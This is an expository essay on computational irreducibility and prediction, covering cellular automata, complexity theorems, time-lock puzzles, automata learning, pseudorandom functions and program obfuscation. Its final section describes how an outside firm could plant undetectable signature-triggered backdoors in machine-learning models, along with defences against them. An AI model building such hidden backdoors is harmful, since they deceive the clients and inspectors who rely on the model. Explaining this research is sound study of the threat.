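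After five steps, for example, the cell with k = 1 holds 1, because 1 (001 in binary) and 4 (100) have no 1 in the same position, and C(5, 1) = 5 is odd. The cell with k = 2 holds 0, because 2 (010) and 3 (011) both have a 1 in the middle position, and C(5, 2) = 10 is even. After a million steps, the method still only compares two numbers of at most twenty binary digits. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) counts about n² cell updates for simulating n steps from a single cell, or about a trillion updates for a million steps.

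Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. But when the program starts from a single 1, the column of values at that cell's position begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no known pattern. Wolfram's Mathematica software long used the rule to generate random numbers.

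In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about this central column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often on average, and whether computing its nth value takes at least on the order of n steps of work (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*). *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reported that the column does not become periodic in the first billion steps. Papers from 2026 still describe the questions as open, though there has been some related progress.

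*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that the centre column can't settle into a constant value. If it stayed at 1 from some step on, the cell to its left would have to stay at 0, since a 1 there would turn the centre to 0 at the next step. But Condrey shows that any column can stay at 0 forever only if the row is all 0s or has 1s arbitrarily far to the left, and a row that grew from a single 1 is neither. In Rule 90, the centre can stay at 0 forever if the row starts with a 1 on each side of an empty centre, because the copies arriving from left and right always cancel. Condrey's proof doesn't cover columns that repeat with a period of two or more.

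Other parts of the Rule 30 pattern are regular. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) proves that every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats. Ten places in from the edge, for example, the period divides 256. But the central cell at step n lies n places in from the edge, where the proved limit on the period is roughly 1.6^n steps, so the diagonals don't help predict the centre.

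A shortcut might also work as it does for Rule 90, by reading the binary digits of the step number. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a finite-state machine reading those digits from lowest to highest would need at least 8,191 states to return the value of the central column. This bound follows from the column's first 131,072 values and does not rule out larger machines or other methods.

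*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) argues that if the starting cells are fair coin tosses, every later cell is 1 with probability one half. Its proof relies on the lemma that combining a fair random bit with any other bit gives a fair bit, which is false as stated because combining a bit with itself always gives 0. The result is still right, because every block of new cells has exactly four possible predecessors, so Rule 30 turns uniformly random rows into uniformly random rows. But it doesn't apply to the prize question about the balance of 0s and 1s, which concerns a single, non-random starting row.

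The question about computing effort comes closest to irreducibility, but a "yes" would not prove that Rule 30 is irreducible. It would not rule out a method that took n steps of work, which would be a big shortcut because simulating n steps takes about n² updates.

### What a definition has to rule out

Anyone can quickly look up the 700-millionth value of Rule 30's central column, because Wolfram has published the first billion. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for any single output is one that simply prints it. Nobody would count that as a shortcut, since someone had to run the rule to get the output, but a definition based only on the fastest program can't exclude it. A definition of irreducibility therefore has to require one program that handles an unlimited family of cases, which no finite table can cover.

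For an automaton that starts from a fixed row, the family consists of all the step numbers n, and for a reactive program, all the possible input histories. A table of replies would be impractically large even for short histories. A predictor also has to read every input that affects the answer, which takes time even for the simplest program. Zwirn and Delahaye exclude a similar trivial case when they refuse to call automata such as Rule 2 irreducible. Rule 2 moves a single 1 one place along the row at each step, so its behaviour is obvious, but writing out the nth row still takes about n steps.

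Wolfram's description, that one must go through every step to reach the nth state, is too strict if taken literally. A program could keep a slightly altered version of each state and correct it at the end, which would avoid the automaton's actual states but save no computation. Zwirn and Delahaye also tried and rejected definitions based on how long a description each state needs. An automaton that just adds a 1 at each end of the row at every step is easy to predict, even though the number of digits needed to describe the row keeps growing. They also rejected definitions based on the time needed to compute a state from its shortest description, because a process with yes-or-no outputs can be hard to predict even when each output taken alone is trivial to produce.

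They settled on a definition based on the steps a computation takes. A function f is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must first write down notes on f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1), in that order. A note can be anything that one fixed program can quickly turn into the corresponding value. They prove that if f is irreducible, no program can compute f(n) more than a constant factor faster than the most efficient program that lists all the values one by one.

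Their first definition of "quickly" was too strict, because it allowed the conversion only a vanishing fraction of the average time per step. For Rule 30, that is too little time even to write down the row. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, corrected this and also separated functions that need the whole path for every n from those that need it for infinitely many n. Without this distinction, interleaving an irreducible sequence with a string of 1s would make it reducible, since every other value would be easy to compute. The revised definition assumes that each function has a fastest program, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some functions don't have one, though the known examples are artificial.

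Zwirn and Delahaye left it as an open problem to prove even one explicit function irreducible. They listed six candidates: 2^n written in decimal, n!, the nth prime, the logistic map (a simple chaotic formula) with a limited number of digits, Rule 30 and Rule 110. The first four don't look promising. Zwirn later noted that repeated squaring can reach a high power of 3 while skipping most of the lower powers. The same method works for 2. A program can compute n! by multiplying the numbers from 1 to n in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, without computing (n − 1)!. With fast multiplication, this takes far less time than listing all the factorials up to n!.

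Number theorists can also count primes without listing them, which lets them find the nth prime quickly. They have counted the roughly 1.8 × 10^23 primes below 10^25, far too many for any computer to list. Rounding every value of the logistic map to a fixed number of digits leaves it with finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat. Rules 30 and 110 are the remaining candidates for programs with no shortcut.

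### Limits that are proved

The time hierarchy theorem, proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, shows that some problems have no large shortcut. The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. It uses a program D, whose input is the text of another program p, of length n. D runs p on that same text for n² steps. If p answers yes or no in that time, D gives the opposite answer.

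Suppose that some program q always gave the same answers as D and took at most n² steps. Given the text of q as input, D would run q to the end and then give the opposite answer, so q would differ from D on that input. (Padding the text of q with blanks makes the input long enough that constant factors don't matter.) So no program can always give the same answers as D within n² steps. D itself needs somewhat longer, because it has to keep track of the program it is running. In Zwirn and Delahaye's version, some problems can be solved in about n² (log n)² steps but not in about n². The same argument with 2^n in place of n² produces problems that need exponential time.

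A universal machine can run any program it receives. Zwirn and Delahaye deduce that nobody can speed up such a machine in general by more than about a factor of (log n)², so no shortcut works for all programs. Constant-factor speed-ups don't count, because packing several symbols into one always achieves them. This is the proved part of Wolfram's idea. It concerns all programs taken together, so, like the halting theorem, it leaves open whether Rule 30 has a shortcut.

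Rule 110 is different, because it can carry out any computation. Matthew Cook's proof, published in 2004, makes patterns of cells collide in ways that imitate a universal machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods (2006) then showed that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown, so predicting it for T steps from any given starting row is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could always make the prediction very quickly, they could do the same for every problem that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

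The weaker conclusion that Rule 110 has no shortcut as large as Rule 90's for all starting rows doesn't depend on a conjecture. Rule 90's shortcut works from any starting row, and for a given row the work it takes grows only with the number of digits in T. If Rule 110 had a shortcut like that, a computer could use it to finish exponentially long computations in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Rule 110 may still have a smaller shortcut, or a large one for some starting rows, including the single 1 that Wolfram's pictures start from.

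Many other claims that no shortcut exists rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. Some methods slow this exponential growth, but the hypothesis was that none avoids it. It turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core came from an internal Claude model. Lance Fortnow described the episode that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

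Theorists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version that fell with it, to argue that many familiar methods could not be improved much. For example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed in 2015 that, if the stronger version held, no method could find the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another in much less than quadratic time. Their proof is still valid, but because its assumption is false, it no longer gives any reason to think that such a method is impossible, though this doesn't mean that one exists. The time hierarchy theorem still holds because its proof doesn't depend on any conjecture. The new algorithms don't show that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is still an open question. But for over twenty years most experts had taken the lack of a known fast method as a sign that none existed, and the same kind of evidence is the main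 reason for thinking that Rule 30 is irreducible.

In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Ryan Williams proved that a computer can reproduce any computation of t steps using only about √(t log t) cells of memory. For a trillion steps, this is roughly six million cells, ignoring constants, where the original program might have used a trillion. The method recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so it saves memory but takes much longer than the original run.

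### Speed-ups on regular patterns

In 1984 Bill Gosper published a method, now called Hashlife, that can run some cellular automata far faster than step-by-step simulation. People mostly use it for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Hashlife divides the grid into squares. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the contents of an 8-by-8 square determine the state of its central 4-by-4 square two steps later. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8-by-8 square appears again. It then combines these results into results for 16-by-16 squares four steps ahead, and so on, doubling the length of the jump each time the width of the square doubles.

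If a pattern repeats in space and time, almost every square is already in the store. A glider gun, for instance, sends out a small moving shape every thirty steps, and Hashlife can compute the pattern trillions of steps ahead in moments. In a disordered pattern, nearly every square is new, so Hashlife stores results it will never use and can be slower than plain simulation.

Even for Rule 30, a table of blocks saves some computation. Any thirty neighbouring cells determine the middle ten cells ten steps later, so a table covering the roughly one billion possible blocks of thirty cells can replace about a hundred cell updates with one look-up. If a computer can look up a block in one operation, using larger tables for longer runs makes the saving grow as the square of the logarithm of n. This shortcut is small compared with n², but anyone who claims that a process is irreducible has to specify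 how large a saving they are excluding.

Hashlife finds repetitions in a pattern as it runs, so it needs no formula for the pattern, and nobody has to know in advance that the pattern is regular. The Game of Life is universal, like Rule 110, so no method can speed up all its patterns in this way. Whether a given run has a shortcut depends on its starting pattern as well as on the rule.

### A shortcut for one party only

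A shortcut may also depend on a fact that only some people know. Suppose we start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The last number is the remainder when 2^(2^10) is divided by 77. Computing it this way takes ten squarings, each of which needs the previous result.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate the answer directly. Multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 60, and Euler's theorem implies that 2^60 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77, so only the exponent's remainder after division by 60 matters. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves remainder 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16.

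Anyone can factorise 77 or notice that the results repeat every four squarings, but neither is feasible with a number of several hundred digits. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner (1996) used this to design time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes together, publishes the product, and uses the shortcut to find the answer that unlocks the message. Everyone else has to do the squarings, and extra computers don't help much because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

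In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind that required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Rivest had underestimated how fast processors would become. Someone who knows the two primes can find the answer with about two thousand squarings.

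Nobody has proved that a solver without the primes must do all the squarings. Time-lock puzzles rest on the assumption that factorising is hard and that there is no other way to avoid the squarings. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes. The published number already determines the primes, so the solver's ignorance of them is logical uncertainty rather than ignorance of a further fact about the world. Two people may therefore have the same program and the same inputs, yet only one of them may be able to predict the output without running it.

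This exposes an ambiguity in the word "irreducible". For any one puzzle, there is a fast program with the primes written into it, so the puzzle is not irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. In practice, though, it is irreducible for everyone except its author, who knows the primes. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, observe that Wolfram doesn't seem to decide whether his principle means that no shortcut exists or that nobody has one. They take it in the second sense, which makes it testable by experiment.

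### An attempt to outrun small machines

Zenil and colleagues tried to predict the results of Turing machines faster than by running them. They tested every machine with two symbols and either two or three internal states. There are 4,096 such machines with two states and 2,985,984 with three. They gave each machine the inputs 0 to 20 and stopped any run that had not finished after 1,000 steps. They then used a program based on Mathematica's tool for recognising number sequences to predict the results of the unfinished runs from those of the finished ones. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, for example, it would fill the gap with 15. The program had to predict each unfinished run's output, number of steps and tape use. The researchers then ran the machines for longer to check the predictions.

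The researchers tested the predictor on 1,684 three-state machines with unfinished runs. At first it filled in wrong values for 45 machines, and for another 108 it missed values that the longer runs produced. The researchers then changed it to look only at the later values in each sequence, and raised the limit on the runs to two million steps. After these changes it failed on 8 machines, or 0.47%. The outputs of those eight grew extremely fast, and their longest run took 894,481,409 steps.

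In a sample of four-state machines, the predictor failed to complete 69 out of 30,955 cases, a success rate of 99.8%. Its mistakes could look reasonable. One machine ran for 14,579 and 21,867 steps on two successive inputs. The predictor gave 45,925 steps for the next input, but the machine took 43,739.

The experiment found shortcuts for nearly all the machines tested, but these machines were tiny and many did something trivial. The four-state sample was also skewed towards easy cases, because the researchers kept only machines that seemed to compute something a smaller machine had already computed. The results don't refute Wolfram's conjecture, which concerns processes that are not obviously simple. The eight failures don't support it either, because another program might find formulas where this one found none. The predictor also worked only from earlier results, and using a machine's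 instructions might have helped.

Notation can also hide a pattern. One machine left alternating 1s and 0s on its tape, which a person looking at the tape would have noticed at once. In decimal, its outputs were 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, 85, and the predictor found a correct but needlessly complicated formula for them.

### Irreducibility in philosophy

Philosophers have used the need for simulation to explain what is new about complex systems. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's parts and their rules, but only by simulating them. A standard example is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that grows and changes for 1,103 steps before settling into still, blinking and gliding shapes. Each step follows from the game's rule, and people learned how long the pattern takes to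 settle by running it. For Bedau, emergence is therefore compatible with the view that large-scale features depend entirely on small-scale ones.

Look-up tables are a problem for weak emergence. Now that the R-pentomino's history is on record, anyone can look up what it does without simulating it. Bedau could reply that somebody had to simulate it first, but that only describes how the history was found unless no other method could have worked, and nobody has shown this for the R-pentomino. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), Bedau argues that the need for simulation is an objective feature of such systems, because any explanation of what they do has to follow the causal chain step by step. In effect, he is claiming that they are irreducible.

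Marius Krumm and Markus Müller make a stronger demand in *Computational Irreducibility and Compatibilism* (2021). They ask in what sense a person could be the source of her own choices if the laws of nature fix everything she does. They propose that she is the source if nobody can reproduce her behaviour without representing, almost exactly, the process that goes on in her. They call this property computational sourcehood. A process can be slow to predict and still lack this property. For example, the person who creates a time-lock puzzle works out the answer without representing most of the squarings.

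Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, objects on behalf of those who think free will requires an open future that if earlier causes completely fix what a person does, it doesn't help that a predictor would have to simulate her. This is the familiar disagreement about whether freedom is compatible with determinism, and facts about computing time can't settle it. Clech also discusses Seth Lloyd, who used similar mathematics more modestly, to explain why people feel free. Lloyd argued that someone making a decision can't in general work out the result faster than by making it.

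These proposals are only as strong as the case that the systems they describe are irreducible, and most authors assume that they are. Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process that leads from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, there might be no way to understand consciousness. They admit that they can't prove irreducibility even for an automaton with an eight-entry table. It is also doubtful that irreducibility would prevent understanding, since people understand how Rule 30 works without being able to predict its central column.

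Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further and claims to prove that every autonomous system is capable of irreducible computation. The paper's definition of irreducibility can't support this claim. Under that definition, a process is irreducible only if the shortest program that turns its input into its output is about as long as the process's running time. But the process's own program produces that output, and its length is fixed. For example, a few lines of code compute the central column of Rule 30 for any number of steps n, while the work grows as n². So no process whose running time keeps growing with its input can satisfy the definition.

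## Predicting replies from earlier replies

A predictor with black-box access has only a program's past replies to go on. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how far such a predictor can get in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined a sealed box containing a machine with finitely many states, whose output at any moment depends only on its state. The experimenter sends in inputs, choosing each one in the light of the outputs so far. One of Moore's machines has four states:

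| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the experimenter has this table, sees the output 0, and wants to know which state the machine started in. Input 0 sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, so no later reply can distinguish them. Input 1 does the same to states 1 and 2. Whichever input comes first therefore destroys evidence that the other would have preserved. Moore compared this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Prediction is easier because it requires only the present state. Moore proved that if no two states behave alike, an experimenter with the table can always find out which state the machine has reached by the end of a suitable experiment.

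An experimenter without the table has to reconstruct it. If two machines with at most n states each ever reply differently, they do so on some history of at most 2n − 2 inputs. Suppose the experimenter can restart Turing's wheel and knows that it has at most three states. The lamp's behaviour over the sixteen possible histories of four inputs is then enough to predict its behaviour over every longer history. With k possible inputs, the experimenter has to test k^(2n − 2) histories, which is 10^12 for ten possible inputs and seven states.

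If nothing limits the number of states a machine can have, no amount of testing is enough to be sure of its later replies. Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment, there is another machine that gives the same replies in that experiment but different replies in some other experiment. For example, a box that has behaved like the wheel for a million clicks may contain a counter that turns the lamp off for good on the next click.

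### The combination lock

Even with a limit on the number of states, some machines take a very long time to identify. Moore's example was a machine that works like a combination lock, behaving normally until it receives one exact sequence. A lock with a code of six decimal digits needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to six. There are a million possible codes, so a tester who tries half of them has only an even chance of finding the right one. Each failed attempt rules out only the code tried. Adding a digit to the code adds one state to the machine and multiplies the number of possible codes by ten.

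Some locks can be tested with somewhat fewer digits. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a wrong digit does not always send the lock back to its starting state, because the last few digits may be the beginning of a correct code, so a tester can overlap the attempts. A single stream of 1,000,005 digits contains every six-digit code, whereas separate attempts would take six million digits.

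A tester may not know whether there is a code to find. A tester who starts out thinking there is a one in two chance that a code exists, and then tries half a million codes without success, should still think the chance is one in three.

### Learning with a teacher

In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm, L*, that reconstructs a machine without trying every history. It relies on a teacher who answers two types of question. In a membership query, the learner names a history and the teacher reports the machine's reply. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a history on which the proposed machine and the real one differ.

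The learner records the replies in a table. *Learning Automata* (Smofsky and Panangaden, 2024) sets out this table in pseudocode. For Turing's wheel, starting in position 1, the learner first finds that the lamp is off at the start and still off after one second, whether the lever is free or held. The learner proposes the simplest machine that fits, which has one state and a lamp that never lights. The teacher replies with the counterexample "free, free", after which the lamp is on.

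The learner adds "free" and "free, free" to the table. At the start and after "free" the lamp is off, so these two histories seem to lead to the same state. But one more free second leaves the lamp off in one case and lights it in the other. The learner therefore adds a column for what happens after one more free second:

| History | Lamp now | Lamp after one more free second |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | off |
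| free | off | on |
| free, free | on | off |

The three rows differ, so the machine has at least three states. To find the transitions, the learner extends each history by one input and looks for the matching row. After three free seconds, for example, the row is "off, off", so the machine is back in its first state. The learner's second proposal is correct, and reaching it took queries on eleven histories, including the empty one, and one counterexample. In general, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

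The combination lock shows how much the teacher contributes. Every short history leaves the lock closed, so the learner's first proposal is again a machine that never does anything unusual. The only counterexamples are histories that contain the code, so the teacher has to reveal it. A learner without a teacher may need up to a million attempts to find it. Angluin suggested testing each proposal on randomly drawn histories instead, which gives a machine that is probably right on most such histories. That is often good enough, but the random histories will usually miss the code.

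Engineers still use L*. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* lists system design and verification among the algorithm's many applications, and describes attempts to extend it to the infinite sequences of events that theorists use to model reactive systems. In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied automata learning to nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, using test sequences in place of a teacher. The learned machines were small enough for a person to read, and they revealed new security flaws in three implementations. The method finds mistakes that a few unexpected messages can trigger, but it would hardly ever find a fault that someone had hidden behind a long code.

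### Whether interaction is more powerful than algorithms

An observer who only has a record of someone else's questions and the replies faces a harder task than Angluin's learner, which chooses its own questions. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with such a record is NP-hard, and Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that a fast method for learning these machines from random examples could be used to break RSA encryption.

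The computer scientist Peter Wegner made a much larger claim for interaction in *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997). He argued that interactive systems, another name for reactive programs, can do things that no Turing machine can, because a traditional algorithm accepts no further input until it finishes. He also pointed out that interactive systems receive infinite streams of input, and that there are more infinite streams than finite texts for a Turing machine to read.

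Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen answered him in *Why Church's Thesis Still Holds* (1998), and Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson argued similarly in 2007. A program has received only a finite part of its input stream when it has to reply, however long the stream is. A Turing machine given the input history up to that moment can compute the same reply. The number of possible infinite streams doesn't matter, because the reply can't depend on input that hasn't arrived yet.

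An interactive system can produce a sequence that no Turing machine could produce alone. A program that repeats its input will do so if somebody types in such a sequence, but the person has then supplied the whole sequence. Dina Goldin, Scott Smolka and colleagues made Wegner's idea precise in 2004 with the persistent Turing machine, which keeps its memory from one input to the next. They proved that such machines can behave in ways that machines without this memory cannot. However, any Turing machine that receives the full history can make up for the missing memory.

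Wegner was right that a function from one input to one output describes an operating system poorly, as Harel and Pnueli had argued twelve years earlier. But his claim about computing power does not follow from this.

### Turing's dare as a definition

Some programs remain unpredictable even to a tester who chooses every question. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such programs and formally defined the kind of unpredictability that Turing had claimed for his Manchester program. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, with one function f_K for each secret key K of n binary digits. Anyone who has the key can compute f_K(x) quickly.

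The definition describes a game in which a coin toss decides whether a box holds f_K, with a randomly chosen key K, or a truly random function, whose reply to each new input comes from fresh coin tosses. The tester sends in any inputs he likes, adapting them to the replies, and then guesses which function is in the box. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time tester does noticeably better than chance. More exactly, for every such tester and every polynomial p, the probability of a correct guess is less than 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

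This also rules out prediction. Suppose a fast method could use some replies to predict one binary digit of the next reply correctly 51% of the time. On a truly random function, it would be right only 50% of the time. A tester could ask for one prediction, check it, and guess "f_K" if it was right and "random" if it was wrong. The tester would then win the game 50.5% of the time, which the definition does not allow.

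The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches n random digits into 2n digits that no fast test can distinguish from random ones. To compute a reply, one applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first digit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. One then applies the generator to that half, uses the next digit to choose again, and continues until the digits run out. A sixteen-figure number has at most 54 binary digits, so a reply takes 54 rounds.

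Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Mathematicians suspect that such functions exist but had not proved it as of 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption*. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because anyone who guesses the key can quickly check it against the replies. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains five worlds that Impagliazzo described, any of which might be ours. In the one he named Algorithmica, P equals NP and every code of this type is breakable, so an observer with enough replies could always meet Turing's challenge to predict new ones.

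In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that one-way functions exist exactly when every fast method fails, on a noticeable share of strings, to find the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a set time. If an observer could always find this length quickly for a program's replies, no program's replies could pass for random ones.

### The assumption after October 2026

One-way functions may still exist even though the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted. They need only resist polynomial-time attacks, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is far from polynomial. It decides 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n before multiplying by that constant. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that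 the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It allows savings as small as the new algorithm's but rules out, for example, any method that takes 2^(L^0.99) steps on inputs of length L. They show that many of the old hardness results still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents, and they list what to assume if it is refuted too. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) takes the same events as a reason to look for limits that need no conjecture. It notes that another long-standing conjecture, about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, was refuted within weeks of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

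Cryptographers had more direct cause for concern in November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm found by an unreleased Claude model. It attacks problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure because it shortens the keys. The algorithm solves some of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is useless in practice, since even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest standard keys, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. According to the same report, separate attacks on structured lattices run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and build on the refutation of the Exponential Time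 Hypothesis.

More than twenty cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's results. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, they recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that people can quickly replace one that fails. They also counted the lack of any improved attack on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence for their security. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking in 2022 why the standards did not accept longer keys in return for less structure, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. Yael Kalai, one of the reviewers, told Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* that cryptographers should think very hard about the assumptions they use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT was more hopeful, saying in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026)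 that only attacks by the best AI models would make people trust cryptography more.

Turing's dare requires much less than these standards do. It works with any one-way function, with or without algebraic structure, so if one family is broken, the others can still be used. The evidence that one-way functions exist is still that many capable people, and now AI systems, have tried to break the candidates and failed. Vaikuntanathan's point applies here, since a candidate that survives a serious AI attack deserves more confidence than one that only people have attacked.

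### Code that gives away no more than its replies

A pseudorandom function is unpredictable only while its key stays secret, because anyone who reads the key in the program's code can compute every reply. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether they can obfuscate a program, or rewrite it so that people can run it but learn no more from its code than they could from its replies.

A combination lock's program can store h(c) instead of the code c, where h is a one-way function, and open when an input x gives h(x) = h(c). If the code has six digits, someone who reads the program can still find it by trying all million codes on their own computer. If it has fifty random digits, there are too many codes to try, so reading the program doesn't help them find it in practice.

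Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method does this for every program. Their proof uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, c and s. Program C returns s if its input is c, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program's text as input, runs that program on c for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is s, and 0 otherwise.

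Someone who has the obfuscated text of both programs can give the text of C to D as input, without understanding either program. D will return 1, because obfuscation doesn't change what the programs do. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D and see their replies will almost certainly never see C return anything but 0. To make D return 1, he would have to give it a program that returns s when given c, and he knows neither number. Having the text therefore lets someone learn a fact that he almost certainly couldn't learn from the replies. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into one program and extended the argument to it.

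The same paper proposed a weaker goal, now known as indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same replies, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might add up the first x odd numbers and another might compute x², with both padded to the same size and running time. After obfuscation, a reader could not tell which one the author had written, and so could not tell whether the author knew the shortcut.

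This does not protect a secret that every program with the same replies would reveal. But Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that it is the best protection possible, since the obfuscated code reveals no more than any other program of similar size with the same replies. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for years. One of those assumptions concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it.

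### Backdoors in machine learning models

A neural network can contain a combination lock too. Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir imagined a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to judge loan applications. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), they showed how the firm could deliver a model that passes every test but approves any application the firm has slightly altered.

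Their general method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a signature, and changes its decision if the signature is valid. The firm can fit a signature into details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of sums of money. A tester who found an application on which the altered and honest models gave different decisions would have forged a signature. Black-box testing will therefore not expose the backdoor if the signature scheme is secure, and secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

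Someone who reads that model's code may notice the signature check. For a simpler type of model, which uses random numbers in its first layer, the firm can hide the backdoor even from a reader who has all the weights and the training data. The firm draws numbers with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction, and they look random to anyone who does not know the direction. Finding the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about unstructured lattices, which the November attacks did not break. The method works only if the firm chooses the random numbers, so a bank could prevent it by supplying them itself and checking the training.

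Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended this to neural networks in general, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Nobody could then tell an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated network without one. But an honest firm has little reason to obfuscate a network, and a cautious client can refuse an obfuscated one.

A client can sometimes avoid a backdoor's effects without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues gave methods for this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). For example, suppose a program should add up the digits of a sixteen-digit number and return the last digit of the total, but a backdoor makes it wrong on some secret numbers. To get the answer for x, the client picks a random number r, adds it to x digit by digit without carrying, and asks the program for its replies to r and to the sum.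 The client then subtracts the first reply from the second, adding 10 if the result is negative, to get the answer for x.

Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so whoever planted the backdoor can't steer the client to a secret number. If the program is wrong on 1% of all numbers, the client's answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several choices of r makes a mistake very unlikely. The method assumes that the correct answers follow a simple rule that allows this arithmetic, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows such a rule for most of what people ask language models to do.

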